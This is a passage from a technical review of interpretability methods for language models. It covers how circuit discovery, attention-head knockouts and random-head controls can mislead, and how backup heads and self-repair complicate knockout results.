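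Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for circuits that differ as much as possible. They worked with connections between components rather than whole heads. After finding one circuit, they repeated the search with a penalty for reusing its connections. For the indirect-object task in GPT-2, this produced two circuits, of 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that shared only 96, or 4.1% of the connections found in either. With everything else set to zero, each circuit gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one on every prompt.

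They also offer a mathematical reason to expect such results. Suppose that each connection e adds a roughly fixed amount c(e) to the model's preference for the right answer. A circuit S then preserves the answer whenever

Σ c(e) over the connections in S ≥ the margin needed for the right answer.

A model with tens of thousands of connections has an enormous number of subsets that satisfy this condition, and many of them barely overlap. In an invented example with six connections that each add 1 and a margin of 3, connections 1 to 3 pass the test, and so do connections 4 to 6. The model adds up all six contributions, so these two circuits are arbitrary halves of a single sum, not rival mechanisms.

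Chen and colleagues' own removal tests cast doubt on their claim that their circuits are alternative mechanisms, all active when the model runs normally. When they removed either circuit from the model, accuracy fell to about 46%, no better than guessing, although more than 90% of the other circuit's connections were still in place. If the other circuit were an independent mechanism, it should still have been able to do the task. The circuits seem to depend heavily on the few connections they share. Across 20 searches, only 11 connections appeared in every circuit, but those 11 alone were enough to solve more than 90% of the prompts. Three of them were enough to solve 86.7%, and deleting these three from the circuits lowered average accuracy to 52.3%.

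The three-connection circuit is a good example of a misleading score. It runs from the input through the first MLP to one attention head, and from there to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified this head as a Negative Name Mover, which lowers the logits of the names it attends to. The circuit has no connections to the head's queries or keys, so the head can't pick out particular words and presumably attends to all of them about equally. It would then lower the logit of "John", which appears twice, more than that of "Mary", which appears once and is the right answer. In the intact model, the same head attends mainly to "Mary" and so lowers the logit of the right answer.

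Chen and colleagues did find working circuits without these three connections, but only after they split the prompts by which name comes first and searched each group separately. This suggests that the two groups may need different explanations.

### One circuit, several mechanisms

A single circuit can also hide more than one mechanism. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, showed this by mixing two unrelated tasks in one set of prompts. One was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in a given box. They used an automated search to find three circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each consisting of the top 5% of connections:

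| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 92% | −17% |
| Entity binding only | 12% | 60% |
| Half of each | 92% | 70% |

Neither single-task circuit explains the other task, but the mixed circuit does well on both. All but 2% of its connections came from one or both of the single-task circuits. A researcher who thought the prompts represented a single task would see a high score and no sign of a problem.

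Rai and colleagues then looked for the same problem within ordinary tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, for example with three people instead of two, or with letters instead of names. In three models, they found a circuit for each variant and tested it on related variants. Of 136 pairs, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in only one direction and 7 in neither. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 93% on its own prompts but 27% when the model had to retrieve the eighth.

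The seven pairs that failed both ways are the best evidence for distinct mechanisms. They include four pairs of indirect-object variants, at least one in each model. The 86 pairs that failed only one way are ambiguous, since one variant may need everything the other needs and more. Rai and colleagues also tried to separate mechanisms automatically, by grouping prompts for which similar connections mattered. This produced circuits that clearly covered different variants in four of the seven pairs, compared with two with random grouping. For the remaining 129 pairs, the method was not consistently better than random grouping.

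Nam and colleagues provide more direct evidence by removing heads. A model can learn what to do from examples ("hot: cold, tall: short") or from an instruction ("give the opposite"). They used five simple word tasks to train gates on attention heads that disable one format while preserving the other, then tested the gates on a sixth task, forming plurals. With the gates trained to disable instructions, accuracy with instructions fell from 98% to 0%, but accuracy with examples fell only from 98% to 92%. The gates trained to disable examples were less selective. Accuracy with examples fell to 0%, but accuracy with instructions also dropped, to 21%. The two formats depend on partly different heads, although the output is the same.

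### Many circuits, one mechanism

Circuits with different connections may still perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which shares an author with the paper by Chen and colleagues, argues this using a copying task. The model reads a sequence of words such as A B C D … A B C and must continue with D. The rule is the same whatever the words are, so the researchers varied only how common the words were in the model's training data. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

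In the largest model, circuits for words of different frequencies shared only 37% of their connections on average, which made them look specialised. But connections that appeared only in the circuit for, say, rare words improved performance on words of other frequencies 81% to 97% as much as on rare words. In every model except the smallest, the connections shared by at least three of the five frequency conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When the researchers swapped the model's internal state at the last word between prompts with common and rare words, the output in these larger models followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time.

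A test that finds no difference is convincing only if it would have detected a real one. The researchers therefore trained small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt determined whether the correct response was to copy an earlier word or to give an answer from a memorised table. In six of these models, disabling attention heads in the later layers impaired only the copying, and disabling MLPs there impaired only the memorised answers. The same circuit tests detected this split in all six models, showing that connections specific to one rule were of no use for the other.

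This result weakens any argument that infers several mechanisms from low overlap alone. It probably applies to much of the variation in Causal Head Gating, where Nam and colleagues did not test whether the different sets of heads compute different things. It also fits the results of Chen and colleagues, whose supposedly separate circuits relied on a small common core.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns against treating a single discovered circuit as uniquely identifying the mechanism. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections recurred in all three searches on the same kind of words, so a single search would have returned mostly replaceable connections. The researchers attribute the variation to unstable searches and to the existence of several minimal circuits for one computation. They leave open whether the models also have several independent routes. Testing that would require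 disabling multiple circuits at once.

The study also covers only one model family, and a change in word frequency is mild and unlikely to make a model switch methods. Its main test is whether a circuit found under one condition works under another. By that test, the seven pairs of variants in the study by Rai and colleagues look like distinct mechanisms. Their threshold for failure allowed for chance variation in the test prompts but not for variation in which circuit the search returned, so repeating the searches would make the conclusion more secure.

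### The same heads, a different algorithm

Transfer tests cannot determine what a circuit computes. In the networks that Méloux and colleagues studied, each perfect circuit had hundreds of interpretations, and all of them would transfer equally well because they describe the same components. The indirect-object circuit has a similar problem.

The three-step algorithm fails when a prompt repeats both names, although GPT-2 small still tends to answer "Mary" and uses the same 26 heads. Changing the algorithm to discard the most repeated name would not fix this, because it would then give the wrong answer when a prompt mentions Mary three times and John twice. Nainani and colleagues added only 10 connections to the original 110 for prompts that mention Mary twice, and 20 for prompts that mention her three times. The extended circuits had faithfulness scores of 77% and 78%.

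Something other than repetition must therefore help the model choose. Nainani and colleagues found that the order of the names matters. When both names were repeated, the model's logit difference was 2.83 if Mary came first in the sentence and 1.20 if John did. They traced this to one of the two Previous Token heads, which gave the first name in the prompt about twice as much attention as the other (0.57 against 0.26). In the original account, this head just records which word came before, whichever name that is. Nainani and colleagues left the rest of the mechanism to future work.

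## How results change with the heads selected

Most knockout studies select a circuit's heads by ranking them. Using a different ranking method, cutoff or set of prompts can change both which heads are selected and the size of the effect. Researchers usually defend their selection by arguing that the selected heads matter far more than random ones. The strength of this defence depends on how they choose the random heads and how many sets of them they try.

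### From a ranking to a set of heads

In top-k selection, a score s, a discovery dataset D and a cut-off k jointly fix the set that a researcher knocks out:

S = the k heads with the highest s(head, D)

The score may measure where a head attends, how much the answer changes when the researcher patches or disables the head, or something unrelated to the task. Some researchers keep every head that scores above a threshold rather than a fixed number k.

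In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) selected heads for the same behaviour, copying, in several ways. Each prompt contains two random tokens A B, then filler, then A again, and the model should continue with B. Pythia 410M, which has 384 heads, did this correctly on 3.7% of prompts before any knockout.

| How Xu chose the heads | Heads removed | Accuracy afterwards | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
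| Highest scores for varied output, with no reference to the task | 6 | 2.1% | 43% |
| Induction as strongest or second-strongest attention pattern | 3 | 0.85% | 77% |
| At least 50 times more attention to B than even attention would give | 11 | 0% | 100% |

Knocking out three heads chosen by their attention reduced accuracy more than knocking out six chosen by the variety of their output. Only 3 of the 11 heads in the bottom row were among the top 30 by the variety score. However, the percentages represent small counts, since 3.7% of 2,000 prompts is only 74 correct answers.

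The cut-off also mattered more in some models than in others. In Pythia 1B, removing 3 heads eliminated 94% of the correct answers, removing 6 eliminated 99%, and it took 11 to eliminate them all. In OLMo 1B, removing 2 heads eliminated 95%, and lowering the cut-off to remove more heads changed almost nothing. A study that reports results for only one cut-off can't show which of these patterns its model follows.

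### Testing on the prompts used for selection

Measured effects contain error because researchers use a limited number of prompts. If they rank heads by measured effect, the top heads will tend to be ones whose effects were overestimated, and measuring them again on the same prompts will repeat the overestimate.

Suppose that none of a model's 144 heads has any effect, and that measurement errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. The top five heads will still show an average effect of about 0.11 on the discovery prompts, but their expected effect on new prompts is zero. With 1,152 heads to choose from, the illusory effect grows to about 0.14.

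Researchers can remove the inflation caused by chance by choosing heads on one set of prompts and measuring the knockout's effect on another, which is called held-out selection. Some inflation can remain if both sets share a peculiarity, such as a sentence template. The inflation is also smaller when researchers rank heads by one measurement, such as attention, and test them by another, such as the damage from a knockout.

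A related problem arises when researchers choose between whole circuits. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits from four automated search methods and kept the discovery prompts separate from the evaluation prompts. The more faithful of two circuits sometimes performed worse on the held-out prompts, even when the same method had found both and they were the same size. In one group of such pairs, choosing by faithfulness under zero ablation lowered held-out performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points.

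### Random heads and rank p-values

Removing any 100 heads may harm a model, so researchers compare the selected set with random sets of the same size. In a layer-matched control, the random set also has as many heads in each layer as the selected set, because some layers matter more than others for almost any task.

A rank p-value expresses the result of this comparison. If a researcher draws R random sets, and b of them have at least as large an effect as the selected set, then

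p = (b + 1) / (R + 1)

If the selected set were another random draw, it would be equally likely to take any of the R + 1 places in the ranking. Its chance of coming first would be 1/(R + 1), so this is the lowest p-value the test can give. A researcher who tests several selected sets has more chances of a lucky result, so the Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. The last column of the table applies this correction to 12 tests.

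| Random sets drawn | Lowest possible p | After correction for 12 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.57 |
| 250 | 0.004 | 0.048 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.012 |

Comparing a selected set of heads with only one random set can't give a p-value below 0.5, even if knocking out the selected set has a much larger effect. Using only a few random sets is still common. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which compares everyday reasoning in people and language models, knocks out up to half of all heads and averages five random sets at each size. Five random sets can't give a p-value below 0.167, although an average with a confidence interval gives some idea of the spread.

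An appendix by Xu shows that a single random draw can mislead. Xu originally used one layer-matched random set of heads for each comparison, then drew eight more for the 11 copying heads in Pythia 1B. Removing the original random set raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%. Removing the new sets gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.30%, with an average of 8.02%. A researcher who had drawn only the set at 0.65% would have concluded that the copying heads hardly differed from other heads in the same layers. In OLMo 1B, all the draws gave similar results and the original one was typical.

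The gap between selected and random heads also depends on the type of test. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of low-resource languages, keeping only the circuit preserved 56.73% of a one-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy under zero ablation, compared with 54.62% for a random set of heads. That difference alone would be almost no evidence for the choice of heads. In the removal test, the loss was 34.55% for the circuit and 19.30% for the random set.

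### Twelve ways to find visual heads

The most systematic study of selection is by Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* They studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model, which answers questions about images. Two earlier groups had each identified heads in such models that attend to the relevant part of an image. Gandikota and Bau called theirs gaze heads, and Park and colleagues called theirs visual retrieval heads. Both groups ranked heads by the attention they pay to a target region:

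score = average over prompts and source tokens i of Σ A(i, j) over the image tokens j in the target region

Here A(i, j) is the attention weight from token i to token j. The formula leaves three choices open:

- **Question:** ordinal ("What is happening in the N-th panel from the left?") or referring ("Find the truck").
- **Attention source:** the tokens i from which the researcher reads the attention. They can be the last token of the prompt, the words of the question or the words of the model's answer.
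- **Images:** comic panels or photographs from COCO, a standard image collection.

Gaze heads come from ordinal questions, the last token and comics. Visual retrieval heads come from referring questions and the question or answer words. Kadir and Sonntag tried all 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations and took the top 100 heads from each, about 9% of the model's total. They then counted how many heads two lists shared when only one choice differed:

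| What differs | Shared heads out of 100 (median) | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (two random halves of the same data) | – | 96–99 |
| Images | 84 | 78–91 |
| Question | 55 | 35–79 |
| Attention source | 49 | 36–79 |

The top row shows that sampling noise did not cause the differences. A researcher could therefore repeat a discovery procedure, get almost the same heads and conclude that the result was robust, even though another equally reasonable procedure would have replaced half of them.

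Most of the instability comes from the last token, a pattern that shows in the wide ranges but not in the medians. When Kadir and Sonntag read attention from the question words, 73 to 79 heads stayed the same after they changed the type of question, compared with only about 36 when they read it from the last token. The question-word and answer-word lists shared 70 to 79 heads, but neither shared more than about 51 with the last-token list.

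The two published families of heads shared 2 of their top 20 heads on this model, and between 25 and 86 of their top 100 on seven other models. Part of this difference comes from the cut-off, since comparable lists on Qwen3-VL-8B share 38 of their top 100 heads. Part of it is chance, because even a random set shared 78 heads with the retrieval list on one of the seven models. The answer to whether the two groups found the same mechanism therefore depends on the model and the cut-off.

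### Which of the twelve sets the model needs

Kadir and Sonntag then tested every set in two ways. To test necessity, they stopped the heads from attending to the image while the model answered a multiple-choice question with four options about what a photo showed. The score is the drop in the probability of the right answer, minus the drop on a photo that showed none of the options. To test steering, they forced the heads to attend to one of four photos in a grid. The score is the probability of the right answer when the heads attend to the correct photo, minus the probability when they attend to a wrong one.

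The table shows the results for the six sets they found with COCO photographs. It omits the random necessity scores, which averaged close to zero.

| Question | Attention source | Necessity | Steering | Steering, average of 20 random sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Last token | −0.002 | 0.159 | 0.092 |
| Ordinal | Question words | 0.036 | 0.169 | −0.056 |
| Ordinal | Answer words | 0.038 | 0.073 | 0.025 |
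| Referring | Last token | −0.002 | −0.132 | 0.257 |
| Referring | Question words | 0.126 | 0.148 | 0.147 |
| Referring | Answer words | 0.010 | 0.102 | 0.084 |

The necessity results support the defenders of head knockouts only for some sets. The referring sets from the question words scored 0.126 with photographs and 0.116 with comics. Both beat all 250 layer-matched random sets, by 17 to 19 standard deviations, and remained significant after correction for 12 tests (p = 0.048). Kadir and Sonntag compared the other ten sets with only 20 random sets each, too few for any of them to reach significance after correction, so their failure to do so is not evidence against them. There is more reason to doubt the last-token sets, because none of them beat all 20 random sets.

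Attention to images alone does not explain the two strong sets' results. The 100 heads with the most attention to images overall scored −0.002. Sets that Kadir and Sonntag designed to cause general damage, such as three entire layers or 400 random heads, scored at most 0.025.

Even so, the model mostly works without the strongest set of heads. Masking it lowered the probability of the right answer from 0.995 to 0.883. In a stricter test, which gave larger effects, Kadir and Sonntag put four photos in a grid and hid only the relevant one from the selected heads. The eight sets selected from question or answer words did 25% to 53% as much damage as greying out the photo entirely, while the sets selected from the last token did at most 1%.

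This test also shows why a p-value should be reported with an effect size. One last-token set scored only 0.001 out of a possible 0.716, yet it beat all 100 random sets because their scores barely varied. Its p-value was 0.010, the same as the best set's, which scored 0.381.

The cut-off changed the necessity scores as well:

| Heads masked | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 | 140 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
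| Referring, question words, comics | 0.036 | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.116 | 0.204 | 0.160 |
| Referring, question words, photographs | 0.015 | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.126 | 0.092 | 0.145 |

Both sets beat their random controls at every size, but which of the two scores higher depends on the number of heads selected. The photograph set scores slightly higher at 100 heads, and the comics set scores more than twice as high at 140. Changing the selection rule to the top three heads in every layer, 108 in all, reduced the photograph score from 0.126 to 0.046.

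A set of heads can score more than its parts combined. The comics set that scored 0.116 shares 79 heads with the corresponding ordinal set. Those 79 scored only 0.033 above their controls, and the remaining 21 scored almost nothing alone. Leaving out the 21 would still lose most of the effect, perhaps because other heads can compensate for a partial knockout.

The advantage of the question words doesn't hold for every model. The effect of the referring, question-word set replicated on Qwen3-VL-4B (0.054) and Qwen2-VL-7B (0.029), but on Qwen2-VL-7B a last-token set was nearly as necessary (0.024). On Qwen3.5-9B, a last-token set scored 0.223, about the same as the question-word and answer-word sets. For these Qwen3.5-9B results, Kadir and Sonntag compared each selected set with only one random set, which they criticise earlier work for doing.

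### Steering with random heads

The steering results support the critics. None of the 12 sets steered the model significantly better than its layer-matched random sets (p-values from 0.14 to 1.0). Individual random sets scored from −0.34 to +0.84. Gandikota and Bau had reported that steering their gaze heads to a chosen comic panel moved the model's answer to that panel 83.1% of the time, but they compared this with only one random set. In a separate suite of tasks, Kadir and Sonntag found that a random set achieved 73% of the steering effect of heads chosen in the gaze-head style.

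This negative result applies to the earlier work's default steering strength, which adds 10,000 to a head's raw attention scores for the chosen photo and subtracts 10,000 for the others, leaving them no attention. In a small pilot, Kadir and Sonntag added and subtracted 3 instead. The two referring, question-word sets then scored 0.869 and 0.789, while their random sets averaged −0.103 and 0.204. Each selected set scored higher than all five of its random sets. Five random sets are too few to establish significance, but the gap suggests that very strong steering may hide real differences between heads.

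### Copying heads in GPT-2 small

The visual heads were tested by a different method from the one used to select them, but Huang used knockouts for both steps. Huang generated 200 prompts of the form "w₁ w₂ w₃ w₄ . w₁ w₂ w₃", where each w is a common English word and the model had to continue with w₄. Huang zeroed each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small on half of the prompts, selected the five whose removal hurt performance most, and tested those five on the held-out half.

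While auditing an existing program, Huang found a coding error that zeroed each head's slice after the output projection instead of before it. Across the 144 heads, the effects from this method had a correlation of only 0.057 with those from the correct method, and the two top-five lists had no head in common. On DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the correlation was 0.001 and the top-five lists again had no head in common. The faulty code would still have given a researcher a ranking of heads and a set of apparent effects.

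Huang also showed that accuracy is a poor basis for ranking heads. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying prompts right, and disabling a head can make the right answer much less probable without changing the model's top choice, which leaves accuracy the same. On addition problems, an unrelated control task, accuracy was 0.0% and could not fall. Huang therefore measured the log probability of the right answer, in nats, which can change in both cases.

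On the held-out prompts, disabling one of the five selected heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats, meaning it typically cut the probability of the right word by about a third. The average was 0.029 nats for random heads and 0.051 for layer-matched heads. None of 1,000 random sets of either kind had an average effect as large as that of the selected five (p = 0.001). Huang disabled the heads one at a time and did not test disabling all five together.

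Luck in selecting the heads doesn't explain the result, because the ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both halves of the data (a rank correlation of 0.974). The comparison with random heads therefore confirms that the ranking replicates, but adds less than its p-value suggests. If both halves rank the heads identically, the top five from one half will by definition beat every other set of five on the other half. Kadir and Sonntag's test was more demanding, since heads with a certain attention pattern need not matter when researchers mask them.

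It is less clear whether the five heads are specific to copying. Huang subtracted their effect on addition from their effect on copying and got 0.139 nats, compared with an average of 0.011 for random sets (p = 0.078). Huang then repeated the experiment once with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to report the result. The difference fell to 0.056 nats and the p-value rose to 0.274, although the effect on copying persisted.

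The first run's results imply that knocking out the selected heads also lowered the log-probability of the correct addition answer by about 0.27 nats. The specificity formula of Barez and colleagues then gives 0.412 / (0.412 + 0.273), or about 0.60, where 0.5 would mean equal harm to both tasks. The heads may therefore serve a general function that many tasks need. However, addition is an awkward control because GPT-2 small can't do it, and a drop in the probability of an answer the model would never give is weak evidence of a lost ability. The specificity test failed on GPT-2 small but succeeded on DistilGPT2 (p = 0.001).

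### Copying heads and induction heads

Huang's method found none of the induction heads that Richard Wang's *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) identified in the same model by their attention on repeated random tokens. One might expect the method to find them, since induction heads copy repeated sequences. (A different Wang, Kevin, led the work on the indirect-object circuit.) In the table, L5H1 means head 1 in layer 5, counting from zero.

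| | Huang | Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking score | Harm from zeroing the head alone | Attention to the token after the earlier copy |
| Top five | L0H0, L0H7, L0H10, L1H3, L11H0 | L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2, L7H10 |
| Effect of knockout | 0.412 nats on average, one head at a time | 60.8% of the copying ability, all five together |
| Random heads | 0.029 nats | 0.5% |

Three of Huang's heads are in the model's first layer, which can't contain induction heads because induction heads depend on a head in an earlier layer. Presumably, either later heads need the output of these three, or removing them disrupts later components generally. Huang does not claim that the five heads perform induction.

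Both lists far outperform random heads, so comparing them with random heads can't show which list is "the copying circuit". The lists also came from different procedures. Huang set one head at a time to zero, which can miss redundant heads, while Wang replaced the outputs of all five heads with their averages.

Wang's results for larger models depend heavily on how many heads are removed. The top five induction heads accounted for 60.8% of the copying ability in GPT-2 small but only 4.7% in GPT-2-medium and 3.6% in GPT-2-large. Someone who removed only those five would have found a copying mechanism in the small model and apparently none in the medium one. Wang also grouped heads by how strongly their weights connect them, without running any prompts. In GPT-2-medium, removing the 47-head group that contained all five induction heads eliminated 93.4% of the copying ability, while removing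 matched random sets eliminated 2.0%.

### Where matched controls break down

Random controls need enough heads outside the tested group to draw from. In Pythia-2.8B, Wang removed a group of 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, including more than half the heads in 17 layers. A layer-matched control had to include some of the same heads in those layers, so 222 of its 443 heads were also in the tested group.

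| Set removed from Pythia-2.8B | Copying ability lost |
|---|---|
| Selected group | 97.1% |
| Layer-matched control | 90.5% |
| Control of the same size, from outside the group and from any layer | 2.9% |

The selection seems to hardly matter under the layer-matched control but to matter enormously under the other control. The layer-matched control is contaminated because it includes selected heads. The other control avoids this but draws on different layers, so it can't separate the importance of the heads from the importance of their layers. The 2.9% result does show that removing 443 heads doesn't necessarily destroy copying.

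In the much smaller GPT-Neo-125M, overlap was a minor problem because only 2 of the 32 control heads came from the selected group. Yet the layer-matched control removed 97.1% of the copying ability, and the size-matched control removed 63.5%. Wang attributes this to the model being so fragile that most large knockouts break copying, and does not count the result as evidence for the selected group.

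A median can also hide a random control that does more damage than the selected heads. In GPT-2 small, Wang separately removed 24 members of the selected group, which reduced copying ability by 13.5%. Removing random sets of heads reduced it by a median of 5.6% across five sets, but one of the five reduced it by 36.1%. Because at least one random set did more damage than the selected heads, the rank p-value is at least (1 + 1)/(5 + 1), or 0.33.

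*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* has a similar limit because of its design. It compares two selected sets of k heads with a random control set of k heads that excludes both. If the selected sets do not overlap, the three sets require 3k heads, so no such control exists once k exceeds a third of the model's heads. The study raises k to half the heads, where a control of that size is possible only if the two selected sets are identical.

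### Opposing heads

Removing more heads does not always remove more of a behaviour, because some heads, like the Negative Name Movers, push against the right answer. Suppose a model's average logit difference is 4.0, of which head A contributes +6.0, head B −1.5 and head C −0.5:

| Heads removed | Logit difference | Share of behaviour remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 100% |
| A | −2.0 | −50% |
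| A and B | −0.5 | −12.5% |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0% |

Removing head A alone makes the model favour the wrong answer, but removing heads A, B and C together makes it favour neither answer. A researcher would therefore report that the knockout reversed the behaviour if they stopped at one head (k = 1), or that it erased the behaviour if they removed all three (k = 3).

Stöhr and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma3-4B, one of their three vision-language models. On some sets of left-or-right questions, removing the top one or two heads made the model prefer the opposite answer, but the preference disappeared once they had removed four. They attribute this to the top head driving the behaviour and lower-ranked heads opposing it.

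That explanation doesn't account for the ranking. They ranked heads by how much each one restored the right answer, so heads that oppose it should come last, not third or fourth. These heads may support the right answer when the top head is present and oppose it when the top head is absent. That would fit Nam and colleagues' finding that a head's role depends on which other heads are active.

The reversal also affects how to read the number of heads that Stöhr and colleagues report as necessary. They report the smallest k at which less than 10% of the behaviour remains, provided this also holds at every larger size they tested. A negative share is less than 10%, so a knockout that reverses the answer counts the same as one that erases it. For Gemma, k is typically one, even on question sets where removing that head reverses the preference. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding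 and testing circuits, avoids this ambiguity by reporting faithfulness with its sign and treating values below zero as inverted behaviour.

Their comparison with random heads still gives strong evidence that the ranking matters in a removal test. The table shows how many heads they had to remove before less than 10% of the behaviour remained, taking the median over their datasets:

| Model | Heads in ranked order | Heads in random order |
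|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 1 | 91 |
| Ministral3-3B | 7 | 208 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 12 | 576 |

Stöhr and colleagues tried only three random orders per model, and they report splitting their data into training and test sets for their steering method but not for ranking the heads. Neither weakness probably explains differences this large. In the keep-only test, however, random orders did about as well as the ranked one, because most heads had to stay intact in both cases.

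## Backup heads and the effects of joint knockouts

Single-head knockouts can rank heads wrongly. If a backup head takes over after a knockout, the head that normally performs the task gets a low score. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) explains this with an example of what philosophers call preemption. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later, so in one sense her throw made no difference.

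In an invented example, head A does a job, and head B, in a later layer, does most of it if A is missing:

| Heads removed | Logit difference | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | – |
| A | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 4.0 | 0 |
| A and B | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Knocking out each head alone gives an effect of 0.4 for A and zero for B. An unrelated head that adds 1.0 to the logit difference would rank above both, even though A and B together account for 3.0.

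A joint effect is superadditive if it is larger than the sum of the single effects, and subadditive if it is smaller. Here the excess is 3.0 − (0.4 + 0) = 2.6, which is also the effect of removing B once A is gone. Subadditive effects arise when heads work in a chain. Suppose instead that A finds a name and B copies whatever A found. Removing either head or both has the same effect of 3.0, so adding the single effects counts it twice.

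### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

The knockouts described so far put an uninformative value into a run on the normal prompt, which researchers call noising. Denoising instead restores one head to its normal value in a run on a corrupted prompt, as Stöhr and colleagues did to rank heads. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), distinguish three ways in which several components can feed another one. In an AND arrangement, the receiver works only if all of its inputs are intact. In an OR arrangement, one intact input is enough. In an ADDER arrangement, the inputs add up. With two equal inputs, the ideal results are:

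| Arrangement | Share lost when one input is corrupted in a clean run | Share regained when one input is restored in a corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 100% | 0% |
| OR | 0% | 100% |
| ADDER | 50% | 50% |

Most circuit searches corrupt a clean run, so they tend to miss OR arrangements, where backups occur. Chen, Zhu and colleagues searched GPT-2 small both by corrupting clean runs and by restoring corrupted ones, and classified each connection by which search found it. They then removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing one AND connection changed the output about as much as removing two, while removing one OR connection changed it little. In the indirect-object task, the OR connections into a component came almost entirely from heads with the same function, while AND connections usually came from heads with different functions.

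Removing circuits found by combining the two searches did more damage than removing equally large circuits found by the noising search alone, and the two kinds of circuit performed about equally well in keep-only tests. The connection labels are less reliable than these results, because some ADDER connections end up in the wrong category if one search returns many more connections than the other.

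Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, express the disagreement between the two directions as an equation:

noising effect = denoising effect + interaction

The interaction is the amount by which a head's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the clean or the corrupted prompt. It disappears if everything after the head simply adds up its inputs, and it is usually small if the two prompts produce similar activity. The choice of corrupted prompt therefore affects how well the two rankings of heads agree:

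| Task and model | Corrupted prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement, GPT-2 small | One word changed between singular and plural | 0.996 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | The two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | Three unrelated names | 0.509 |
| Indirect object, GPT-2 medium | Three unrelated names | 0.15 |

Neither noising nor denoising ranks heads correctly in general. With three unrelated names, the Name Mover L9H9 in GPT-2 small has the highest denoising effect of all 144 heads (2.575), but only the twelfth-highest noising effect (0.294). But denoising ranks the heads that detect the repeated name too low. All nine Duplicate Token, Induction and Previous Token heads are in the top 26 under noising and only one is under denoising, because their contribution depends on other heads being active at the same time.

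Interactions can also make a circuit look more important than the whole set of heads. Corrupting the 26 heads of the indirect-object circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Corrupting the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was also corrupted. Shi and colleagues found the same effect when they cut connections.

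Compiled models rarely show these effects. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found essentially no interaction for any component in 99 of 129 programs compiled with Tracr. Shi and colleagues' tests passed on such programs, but passing there is not evidence that a method can cope with backups.

### From backup name movers to self-repair

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found the eight Backup Name Movers by ablating the three Name Movers and then measuring each remaining head's direct contribution to the logits.

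Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the Name Movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. To check that the backups caused the recovery, they removed the Name Movers again but fixed the eight backups' outputs at their values in the intact model. This lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57.

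In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated whole attention layers while models recalled facts, and measured each layer's effect on the logits. Another attention layer often compensated for the missing one, which they called the Hydra effect. Late MLPs also lowered the logit of the model's most likely next token, so part of the apparent compensation could come from these MLPs lowering it less after an ablation. The effects appeared even in models trained without dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training and would be an obvious reason for backups to develop.

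In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads in models of several families and sizes, using the full range of training text instead of one narrow task. Self-repair occurred throughout, but it was incomplete on average and varied widely between prompts, sometimes restoring more than the head had contributed. They identified two partial causes, neither of which requires a second head that does the same job. One is the final LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream before the model computes its logits. Removing a head can change the scale and so increase the effect of the remaining components. The other is a small number of neurons that normally erase part of a head's output and erase less when the head is missing.

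Even the eight heads in the original example do not all behave alike. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues found that three of the four heads that most closely resemble Name Movers (L9H0, L10H1 and L10H10) had almost the same effect whether or not the Name Movers were knocked out. L10H2 behaved more like a backup, as its effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31 after the knockout. L11H2 went from hurting the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24).

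### Whether backups switch on

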